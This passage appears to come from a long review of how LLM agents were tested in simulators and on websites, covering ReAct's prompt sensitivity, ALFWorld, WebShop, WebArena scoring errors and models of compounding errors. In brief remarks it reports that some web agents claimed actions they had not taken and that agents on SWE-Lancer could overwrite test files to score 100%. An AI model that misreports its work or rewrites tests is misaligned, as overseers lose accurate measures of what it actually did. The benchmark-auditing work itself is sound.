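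| Reversed order within thoughts | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple" |
| Failed actions added, thoughts removed | The agent tries to close a cabinet while at the fridge, and nothing happens |
| Failed actions with explanations | "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3" |
| Synonyms for objects and places | "go to refrigerator 1" instead of "go to fridge 1" |
| Different goal location, useless repeats | The agent returns to tables it has already checked |
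| Shortest route | The agent goes straight to the bin that contains the apple |
| Another task type | Exemplars about examining an object under a lamp, for a game about putting one somewhere |

The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 test games. To save money, GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60, ten of each type. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way with 134 games and 13 points with 60. Bhambri and colleagues report margins that correspond to 100 games for every model, which are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus.

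### Moving and replacing the thoughts

These are the success rates in the journal version, in percent:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
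| Gathered, names removed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions, no thoughts | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Putting all the thoughts at the start raised success on all four GPT models by 11 to 20 points. This is evidence against the idea that an agent has to alternate between thinking and acting. Thoughts may still be useful, since the agent still writes a plan before it begins.

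In one printed example, the goal was to put a pencil on a shelf. With the original prompt, the agent found the pencil but rejected one shelf because it was empty and the next because it had a mug on it. It finally tried to leave the pencil on a desk. With the thoughts in the prompt gathered together, the agent wrote one plan and succeeded.

The June version of GPT-4 did better without thoughts, winning 42 of 60 games instead of 16. Yao and colleagues found the opposite with PaLM. The prompt with failed actions, which the researchers treat as a form of guidance, also left out the thoughts. For GPT-4, that omission may explain the whole improvement with that prompt.

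Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts barely affects performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results support this, at 27.6% with the original thoughts and 30% with the placebo. But Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18, a gap that chance would produce well under one time in 100.

The claim is also weaker for GPT-3.5-Instruct than it first appeared. The preprint reported a score of 44.7% for this model with the original ReAct prompt, which made most of the altered prompts look about as good as the original. The journal version changed that score to 50.7%, so the placebo prompt now scores almost 10 points lower. The journal text still describes failed actions as an improvement for the GPT models, although both versions of that prompt now score below the original on GPT-3.5-Instruct.

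Claude's results also don't prove that good thoughts help much. It won 43.3% of its games without thoughts and 53.3% with failed actions and no thoughts, both within the margin of error of the original. Its two lowest scores came with the placebo and with explanations of past failures. Irrelevant thoughts may have hurt more than relevant ones helped.

### Exemplars from the wrong task

Changes to the tasks in the exemplars had the largest effects:

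| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, useless repeats | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | Prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
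| One matching, one from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

A single matching exemplar was usually enough. Apart from GPT-3.5-Instruct, no model lost more than 7 points when one of its two exemplars came from another type of task, and Claude's score rose slightly. Including exemplars of all six task types also made little difference. But the researchers always placed the matching exemplar last, where it had worked best in a trial with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so someone had to know the type of each task beforehand.

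Changing the goal location in the prompt's examples made no clear difference to any model's results. But the altered examples also contained pointless repeated searches, and the goal in the printed example is still the side table, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of goal location alone.

The printed prompt shows a flaw in the synonym test. The researchers replaced words automatically, and the replacement for "pen" also changed the command "open". The example therefore taught the agent to type "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", which is not a valid command in the game. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have dropped to 1.6% because it copied this command. GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only 3 points and Claude only 7.

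### The missing commands

The collapse with two mismatched exemplars is the main evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but the models may also have failed because the exemplars didn't show the commands they needed. The GPT models received no list of commands, so they could learn what the game accepts only from the exemplars. A game about heating came with exemplars about putting an object somewhere, which doesn't require the "heat" command. A game about putting came with exemplars about examining an object under a lamp, which an agent can do without putting anything down.

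By the same reasoning, the examples for five of the six task types would have lacked a necessary command. The exception is putting two objects somewhere, for which the prompt contained examples about heating. On the other five, an agent that reasoned perfectly could still have failed by typing a sensible command in the wrong form.

Two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid this problem. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the game required putting two, success fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object and the game only required putting one somewhere, success fell from 18% to 0%. In both cases, the examples presumably contained every command the agent needed.

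The first drop is hard to explain by missing commands or chance. But Bhambri and colleagues don't specify whether the 52% comes from two-object games with matching examples or from one-object games. If it comes from one-object games, part of the drop reflects a harder task. The second drop is about four games in the full test set.

### Scores far below the original

None of these models came close to ReAct's original results on the household games when given the same prompt. GPT-3 had completed 78.4% of the 134 games in Yao and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 50.7% of them, and GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the 60 games it was tested on.

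Much of the difference may come from the format of the models' replies. After a thought, the next action was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o won no games, with or without thoughts, because the game couldn't process the explanations it added to its actions.

Adding one instruction to the prompt could greatly change a model's success rate. The Claude models scored 0% with ReAct's original prompt, so the researchers told them to reply with one action at a time and nothing else. Claude Opus then reached 56.6%, but the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%.

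Bhambri and colleagues reasonably take this as further evidence that ReAct is brittle, but it also makes their scores a poor measure of how well the models can plan. With the different set-up in *Better than Your Teacher*, GPT-4o completed about two-thirds of the unseen household games instead of none.

The results in the simulated shop are even harder to interpret. ReAct succeeded there on 40% of requests with PaLM, but no model in the new tests exceeded 9% with any prompt. The researchers suggest that their random sample of requests had less in common with the example in the prompt, but Yao and colleagues also used a single example for varied requests. Simply buying the first search result succeeds 9.6% of the time, so agents that do worse probably have a more basic problem, such as writing commands the shop doesn't accept.

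### Copying, retrieving or reasoning

The dispute involves three explanations of what exemplars do for an agent:

- **Copying a format.** The exemplars teach the model which commands exist and how to write them. The model already knows enough about kitchens to do the rest.
- **Retrieving a plan.** The model follows the sequence of steps in the most similar exemplar and substitutes the new objects. Bhambri and colleagues favour this explanation and call it "approximate retrieval".
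- **Reasoning.** The model uses its written thoughts to work out the next step from the goal and from what it has observed, even if no exemplar contains that step.

To separate them, researchers would first have to list every command in the prompt, so that no set of exemplars gives the agent an advantage in format. They could then run two tests, for which the explanations predict different results:

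| Test | Copying a format | Retrieving a plan | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars from another task type | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
| Placebo thoughts, same actions | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

The placebo test would also need a version without any thoughts, to check whether the placebo itself lowers the score. A model might also reason without writing its reasoning down, so a good score with placebo thoughts would be evidence only against the value of the written thoughts.

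The existing results give each explanation some support. GPT-4o failed every game because of format, so format clearly matters. The drop from 52% to 9% suggests that GPT-3.5-Instruct relied heavily on the plan in its exemplars, because it struggled to repeat a sequence it had just seen. Claude's drop with placebo thoughts and the game that ReAct won after a person edited two of its thoughts both suggest that what an agent writes can influence what it does.

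The results with the shortest-route exemplars are evidence against the idea that the models simply copied the exemplars' actions. In these exemplars, the agent goes straight to the right place, so a model that copied its actions would have no procedure for searching a room. Yet both versions of GPT-4 won about twice as many games with these exemplars as with the originals. However, the exemplars still contained a thought that listed likely places to look, which may have been enough of a hint.

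Bhambri and colleagues are therefore right that an agent's score with closely matched exemplars is weak evidence of how it will do on a new type of task. Their stronger claim, that ReAct succeeds because its exemplars resemble the task and not because of its reasoning, goes beyond their evidence. They tested models that behaved very differently from PaLM and GPT-3, and their most important experiment changed both the available commands and the plan.

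### Prompt sensitivity after 2024

Researchers are still studying how the order of examples in a prompt affects results. *Order Matters* (2025) concludes that the effect is significant and that an order that works well everywhere is difficult to find. *PLR* (2026) is also about reordering examples. Both papers concern few-shot prompting in general, and agents may respond differently. The household results in the journal version come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how sensitive the agents of 2026 are.

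Developers can rely less on examples in the prompt by training an agent for its task, as with TRACE. But a trained agent can also depend on familiar wording, as Micheli and Fleuret's fine-tuned GPT-2 did when people phrased the household goals in their own words.

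## What simulated homes and websites can show about autonomy

ReAct tested its agent in a text game set in a household and in a simplified copy of Amazon, while CC-Net worked on tiny artificial web pages. The simulators of 2022 could show that one method planned better than another under the same conditions, but not how often an agent would finish a job in a real home or on a real website without help.

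Three questions help to judge such a test:

1. Does an agent need the skill in question to pass?
2. Does the score track success?
3. Does the result carry over to real conditions?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call the first property task validity and the second outcome validity. They found task validity badly lacking in τ-bench, which tests agents that handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the records unchanged. An agent that only returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

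### A household made of sentences

ALFWorld is based on ALFRED, an earlier set of household tasks in a 3D simulator. Shridhar and colleagues gave each 3D scene a matching text game. When the agent goes to a table, the game lists every object on it by name and number. The agent can use 11 kinds of command, some of which cover several physical actions. "Heat", for example, includes putting the object in the microwave and starting it.

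To pass, an agent has to search sensibly, remember the goal and do things in the right order, but it doesn't have to recognise or grip a mug. The score should measure success accurately because the game's software records exactly where everything is.

Shridhar and colleagues also tested how well their trained agent, BUTLER, could move from the text game to the 3D simulator. A vision system named the objects in each image, and a controller turned the agent's text commands into movements, using a ready-made map of the room. These are the success rates in rooms the agent had not seen in training:

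| Task | Text game | 3D simulator | 3D simulator, perfect vision and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 50% | 24% | 31% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 39% | 0% | 12% |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 74% | 22% | 41% |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 83% | 16% | 60% |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 91% | 19% | 27% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 65% | 8% | 29% |
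| One agent trained on all tasks | 35% | 10% | 26% |

The agent trained on all tasks fell from 35% success in the text game to 10% in the simulated home. Giving it perfect vision and movement restored 16 of the 25 lost points, so most of the loss came from errors in seeing and moving. Much of the rest probably came from physical limits that the text game leaves out, such as a pot being too large for the microwave. The text scores are also somewhat inflated, because the agents were selected for their performance on the evaluation games.

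Results in the text game didn't reliably predict which tasks would be hardest in 3D, either. Cooling an object had the highest success rate in text, but in 3D its rate was lower than that for putting an object somewhere. When people phrased the goals in their own words, the overall 3D success rate fell further, from 10% to 3%.

ReAct played only the text game, so its 57% average there measures planning with perfect information about what is in view. Its score might have dropped less than BUTLER's in the 3D simulator, or more. Even a good 3D result would leave out the problems of a physical robot. SayCan's robot did worse in a real kitchen than in a mock copy of the same kitchen.

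Text games can still be useful for training. BUTLER practised about seven times as fast in text as in 3D. When the researchers gave every agent perfect vision and movement, the one trained only in text completed 34% of the tasks in unseen 3D rooms, compared with 23% for the one trained only in 3D.

### Plans that can run and plans that sound right

In January 2022, a few months before SayCan, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether language models could plan housework without further training (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*). They used VirtualHome, a simulator in which a humanoid figure carries out a list of simple steps, such as walking to the sofa and sitting down. VirtualHome has 42 basic actions, which combine with its objects to give 47,522 possible steps.

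The researchers gave each model one example and asked for plans for 88 tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. They measured executability, the share of plans that the simulator could read and that met common-sense conditions, such as the fridge being open before anyone takes the milk out. They also measured correctness by having ten people judge whether the steps would complete the task.

| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
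|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39% | 29% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters, writing freely | 18% | 65% |
| Codex with translation | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, writing freely | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 with translation | 73% | 66% |
| People using the simulator's own commands | 100% | 70% |

GPT-3's freely written plans got higher ratings than human-written plans, but only 8% of GPT-3's plans could run. After the model writes each step, the translation method replaces it with the most similar allowed command, and the model continues from that command. The method also picks an example that resembles the task.

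Translation made GPT-3's plans about nine times as likely to run, but their correctness fell by 12 points. With ten raters, that drop could be chance, although Codex's ratings also fell, by 10 points. Huang and colleagues found two main sources of error: translation did poorly on compound steps such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans stopped too early.

Some of the early stops occurred because VirtualHome lacks actions and objects that certain tasks need. Ordering a pizza there, for example, may involve only walking to a computer, switching it on and typing. These limits also help explain why plans written by people using the same commands reached only 70%.

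Executability and human ratings can each be misleading on their own. Small models often produced executable plans by copying the example plan, which was for a different task. Raters sometimes accepted "go to bed" as a complete plan for going to sleep, perhaps because they filled in the missing steps themselves.

The planner also received no information about the room, so it wasn't a language-model agent in the sense used here. Huang and colleagues assumed that some other system could carry out a step such as "grab cup". Their results are good evidence that large language models can describe how household tasks are usually done, but little evidence about whether a robot could complete them.

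*Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, a follow-up from October 2022, gave the planner information about its surroundings. It reports that executability rose by 310% and correctness by 147% over an earlier method. These are relative gains, which look large when the starting point is low. The paper also measured correctness automatically instead of asking people.

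### Simplified websites

WebShop uses real products with untidy descriptions from Amazon, but the site has only four kinds of page: search, results, product and further details. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode, so the agent never has to log in or pay. The agents in the WebShop paper also read a stripped-down text version of each page, while the human shoppers used ordinary web pages.

The task requires some skill, since buying the first search result rarely works. The score is less reliable because it depends on hidden product attributes, which Yao and colleagues found by looking for distinctive word pairs in the product texts and removing the meaningless ones by hand. A product can have the right attributes without being what the customer wanted, as with ReAct's banana chips.

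WebShop is the only one of the four simulators whose makers tested agents on the real thing. They took 100 of the test requests to Amazon and eBay, without further training, and scored the agents' choices by hand. These are the success rates:

| Buyer | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: buy the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
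| People | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in the simulator and somewhat worse on eBay. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 27% is about 19% to 36%, so the test could have missed a moderate drop, but the results rule out one as large as the drop in ALFWorld.

Training was less of an advantage on Amazon, where the simple rule did better, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. The trained agents' lead over the rule shrank from about 19 points to 6 or 8, and a lead that small could be chance. Their 14-point lead on eBay is harder to attribute to chance.

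A small program made the transfer easier by converting the real pages into WebShop's simplified format. The test measured only whether the agent chose a suitable product. ReAct was not included, so it is unknown whether its 40% success rate would carry over to real sites.

MiniWoB++ pages are much simpler still. An agent mainly needs to find and use the right controls, and the tasks take people only seconds. Programs check the result exactly, so the score tracks success on these small tasks. Yao and colleagues criticise the original MiniWoB for lacking decisions that span several pages.

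### Why researchers use simulators

Controlled experiments are hard to run on real websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *WebArena* that sites change without warning and block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Two agents tested a month apart may therefore face different tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection based on real websites, and reported in *An Illusion of Progress?* that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions.

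In a simulator, every agent can start from the same state, and researchers can repeat the test years later. Mistakes are harmless, since a wrong purchase in WebShop spends no real money. Automatic scoring also saves a lot of work. When Xue and colleagues tested agents on live websites, they had at least two people judge each of 1,800 attempts.

A simulator can have these advantages without being as simple as those of 2022. Zhou and colleagues argued that earlier environments, including WebShop and VirtualHome, made tasks easier than they are in reality. They designed WebArena to be more realistic while still letting researchers reset it and rerun tasks.

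### WebArena

WebArena contains working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software developers and a system for managing a store. It also has a map, a calculator and a copy of English Wikipedia. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route on the map and write the route into a file on the developer site.

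When WebArena launched in 2023, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of its tasks, and people completed 78.24%. The researchers had tried prompts that made the model reason before acting, as ReAct does. ReAct had scored 40% in WebShop using PaLM, an older model. This suggests that WebArena was probably much harder, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Later agents did much better. *WebOperator* (December 2025) lists results from 15.0% for a basic GPT-4 agent to 53.0% for ScribeAgent, which uses GPT-4o. The comparison predates 2026 models, so it doesn't show the limit of current agents.

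A perfect agent might not reach 100% in any case. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed, out of 684 tasks that don't use the map. About 134 of them had a faulty task description, a wrong reference answer or a scoring problem. If no agent can pass those, the highest possible score is

(684 − 134) / 684 ≈ 80%

This is close to the human score of 78%. The true limit may be lower, because the reviewers didn't check the other 455 tasks for errors.

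Developers have responded by repairing the test. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper by the makers of a web agent, describes corrections to 71 WebArena tasks and replaces part of the scoring. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome because it is scoring its own agent. *WebATLAS* (2025) used WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that other researchers had checked for quality. Because several versions are in use, two WebArena scores may not be comparable.

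### How large the scoring errors are

Xue and colleagues compare the verdicts of WebArena's own checker with those of people who reviewed the same attempts, using data from an earlier project called AgentRewardBench:

| Model behind the agent | Success according to the checker | Success according to people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 55.1% | 24.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 16.7 points |
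| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% | 4.0 points |

The checker scored every agent too low, by very different amounts. It ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although human scores favored GPT-4o by a wide margin. The percentages are consistent with about 78 attempts per agent, so the reversal could be chance, but a 24-point gap between the checker's scores and human scores on the same attempts is too large to dismiss. The amounts may differ because better agents find correct solutions, or word correct answers, in ways the checker isn't designed to accept.

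The checker also passed some failed attempts. On WebArena, people agreed with only 79% of its passes. Zhu and colleagues found two causes: an answer can pass if it contains the right text among irrelevant material, and the language model that judges replies accepts an empty reply when a task has no valid answer. They estimate that such faults raise scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Among the attempts people reviewed, false failures clearly outnumbered false passes.

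Wrong verdicts are common on other tests too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had counted as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was impossible. One impossible desktop task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

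If an agent has an official score of 50% and 10.7% of the attempts scored as failures actually succeeded, its score should rise by about 5 points. The rate varies by benchmark. On WebArena, 5 of 23 attempts scored as failures had succeeded. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business database, so automatic scoring can be accurate when success leaves clear evidence.

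*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a careful way to correct such errors. Reviewers change a failure to a success only when there is good evidence, such as the state of the website, that the agent met the requirements. They publish both the original and the corrected score. But this audit, like Dong and colleagues', corrects only recorded failures, so it can only raise an agent's score. Reviewers would also have to check the recorded successes to know whether the corrected score is too high.

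Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven and weaknesses in reporting in all ten. Some errors were far larger than WebArena's:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Website changes broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |
| KernelBench | Tests of the agent's code varied too little | Scores were about 31 points too high |
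| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |

### Real websites can also mislead

Using live websites doesn't guarantee a valid test. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 real sites, and some developers had reported success rates near 90%. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so an agent could pass about half of them without operating a website.

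WebVoyager's automatic judge was also unreliable. It took the agent's final response into account, and agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't.

Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these. People then graded six full web agents. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%. One of them was SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, which three newer agents did not beat.

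*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran other agents on the same tasks. The best, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored 42.3%. The software around a model also has a large effect on results, and it differed from Operator's, so the lower score doesn't mean that agents had become worse.

Even this test is easier than the open web in one respect, because Xue and colleagues left out sites protected by CAPTCHAs, which an agent working for a real user would sometimes encounter.

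### Which claims of 2022 hold up

Simulators were best suited to comparing methods. PaLM played the same ALFWorld household games under the same rules with ReAct and with its acting-only version, so the finding that written thoughts helped is sound. Scoring errors can affect one side of such a comparison more than the other, as they did with Claude and Qwen on WebArena, but this is less likely in ALFWorld because it keeps an exact record of every object.

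Results in VirtualHome supported the claim that large language models can write sensible plans for housework. Tests on SayCan's physical robot were needed to measure how often such plans led to a finished task. WebShop results supported the modest claim that agents trained in a simplified shop could choose products on real shopping sites about as well as in the simulator, if the pages were simplified. On MiniWoB++, CC-Net reached a human-level average on short, familiar tasks, which is a much narrower achievement than using a computer as well as a person does.

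ReAct's 71% success rate in simulated homes was measured without requiring it to see or move, and its 40% success rate on a simulated shopping website covers only choosing a product. These results therefore don't support a forecast of how much of a person's housework or shopping ReAct could take over.

The scores also leave out most side effects, which matter a lot when nobody is watching the agent. ALFWorld, for example, scores whether the agent reached its goal, so an agent that leaves every kitchen drawer open can still pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a test also check the parts of the environment that the task should not change.

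## How errors accumulate over many steps

A household game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 steps, and one of SayCan's kitchen runs took 16. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most tasks this long, because each step is another chance to make one. A simple formula describes this effect, but it doesn't account for whether the agent can repair its mistakes or whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

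### The simple model

Suppose a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and the agent can't repair an error. It gets through the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and all n with

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | About 7 steps |
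| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | About 69 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% removes nine in ten errors and lets it complete tasks about ten times as long.

The formula also works backwards. SayCan fulfilled 47% of its long-horizon instructions. If each of them needed ten steps, the success rate per step would be

p = 0.47^(1/10) ≈ 0.93

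Ten steps is an assumption, since Ahn and colleagues say only that their instructions ranged from a single skill to "10+ in a row". The implied success rate per step is 91% with 8 steps and 95% with 16. The small sample adds uncertainty, as the 95% range for whole-task success, 25% to 70%, corresponds to 87% to 96% per step over ten steps.

### Where the model fails for SayCan

Most of SayCan's failures on long instructions came from stopping early. That risk arises mainly after the robot has delivered the first of several objects, and it is absent when the request is for a single object, however many steps the task takes. It is therefore possible that no step in SayCan had a 93% chance of success.

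The movements also differ, since driving to a known position is probably easier than gripping a can. SayCan carried out 7 of the 11 long plans that it got right. If only four steps in ten could fail, each of those four would have succeeded about 89% of the time.

Errors can also be correlated, because some tasks are harder than others at every step. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its tasks and 87% in the other half. The average is 93%, but the agent completes 58% of its ten-step tasks, compared with 48% if every step had the average rate. Over 50 steps, the figures are 30% and 3%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. Using an average rate in the formula can therefore greatly underestimate success on long tasks.

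### Adding repair

The assumption that no error can be repaired is easy to relax. Let d be the chance that the system detects a failed step, and r the chance that it then repairs the failure. The effective success rate per step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

and the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ. Take p = 0.93, and suppose the system notices 80% of its errors and repairs 90% of those. Then

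q = 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.98

The agent now completes 82% of ten-step tasks instead of 48%, and 37% of 50-step tasks instead of 3%, although its basic skills haven't improved.

The formula multiplies the probability of detecting an error by the probability of repairing it, so even perfect detection doesn't help if the agent can't make the repair. The formula also assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage, so it fits a robot that drops a can and can pick it up again, but not one that breaks an egg.

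### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

A follow-up on SayCan's robot tested how much it helps to tell the language model when a skill has failed. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, added written feedback to the language model's prompt while the robot worked. (Wenlong Huang was also the first author of the VirtualHome study.) They used three kinds:

- **Success detection:** after each skill, a classifier judges whether it worked.
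- **Scene description:** a vision system, a script or a person lists the objects present, or the parts of the goal achieved so far.
- **Human answers:** the language model asks a question about the scene or the user's wishes, and a person replies.

In the kitchen, the researchers continued to use PaLM with SayCan's affordance scores. In some runs, people deliberately interfered with the robot's movements to make a skill fail. The robot could sometimes recover by retrying the skill, but other times it needed a different one.

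| Tasks | SayCan | With success detection | With success detection and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without disturbances** | | | |
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling objects and driving | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| **With disturbances** | | | |
| Handling objects | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling objects and driving | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
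| Drawers | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan failed almost every disturbed task, as the simple model predicts when someone forces an error and the system can't repair it. With both kinds of feedback, the robot did equally well on tasks that involved driving, with or without disturbances. On drawer tasks, feedback let the robot recover in fewer than half of the disturbed runs.

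The test had 120 runs. If these cover all three systems, each system had about 40 runs and each cell in the table about seven, so the individual rows are weak evidence. The overall rise from 30.8% to 60.4% is hard to attribute to chance, but the gain from success detection alone could be.

In the kitchen, a person supplied the lists of objects, so 60.4% isn't the success rate of a robot working alone. This comparison didn't include human answers, and the only evidence for them is examples. In one, the robot couldn't lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person told the language model why, it proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task.

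A smaller test did use machine vision. A robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks or sort fruit from bottles, with ten runs per task, while researchers added random errors to its movements. The planner succeeded in 20% of runs when it received a list of objects only at the start. Success rose to 45% when the system updated the list after each step, 40% when it instead told the planner whether each movement had succeeded, and 90% when it did both. The robot didn't retry failed movements unless the planner was told about them, and it left out objects that had been hidden at the start if the list wasn't updated.

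Better feedback couldn't make up for a weak skill. In a simulator with 50 runs per task, the best feedback raised success at stacking all the blocks only from 4% to 26%. Feedback also caused new errors in the kitchen. If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a step it has already completed, and if it misses a failure, the planner continues as though the step had worked. In some runs, the language model ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that weren't there.

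### Repeating a step and repeating the whole task

ReAct's repetition loops are a more extreme case of unused feedback. The search results contained the information needed to detect the error, but the formula's r was close to zero. A retry helps only if the agent does something different or chance could change the result.

WebGPT avoided the need to repair individual steps by making 64 complete attempts. Even if an agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is

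1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

A person or program then has to find a good attempt. Of the 64 attempts, on average about 3 would be good and 61 bad. A judge that accepted every good attempt and one in 20 of the bad ones would accept about as many bad attempts as good ones.

Retrying a whole task also requires actions that do no harm when repeated. WebGPT could repeat its searching and reading 64 times without changing anything on the web. An agent that sends emails or buys products can't do the same unless it works in a copy of the real environment or stops before the final step.

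### LeCun's argument that errors doom language models

The formula became part of a wider dispute in March 2023, when Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. "Autoregressive" means that a model writes each token on the basis of the ones before it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Each token that a model writes has some probability e of taking the answer off course.
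2. This probability is constant, and errors are independent of one another.
3. The model can't correct itself once it has gone wrong.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection has to concern the premises or the claim that such models are doomed.

Under the first premise, every token is a chance to fail. But a sentence can often be worded correctly in many ways, and only a few of its tokens may decide whether it is true. An agent's task likewise has fewer decisive actions than tokens, so the relevant n can be much smaller than the number of tokens in the text.

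LeCun's assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate is inaccurate, but the actual pattern can be better or worse than he assumed. When errors cluster in hard tasks, more of the easy tasks are free of them. But an early error can also make later ones more likely.

The premise about correction is the weakest in LeCun's argument. A model can write that its last step was wrong and try another, and an agent also receives new observations. Inner Monologue's robot recovered from many forced failures without any change to the language model's weights. ReAct's loops show that recovery isn't automatic, but the argument holds only if recovery is impossible or very rare.

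Even if all the premises held, "doomed" would require e to remain too large for useful tasks. An answer of 1,000 tokens is correct half the time if e is about 0.07%, and cutting e to a tenth of that makes the answer ten times as long for the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use assumptions similar to LeCun's to make this more optimistic point. The length H at which an agent's success rate falls to s is

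H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task (s), raising the success rate per step (p) from 99% to 99.5% doubles the possible task length from 69 steps to 138. On a benchmark of single steps, the gain would be only half a percentage point.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or know anything else, so the test isolated the ability to carry out a given plan.

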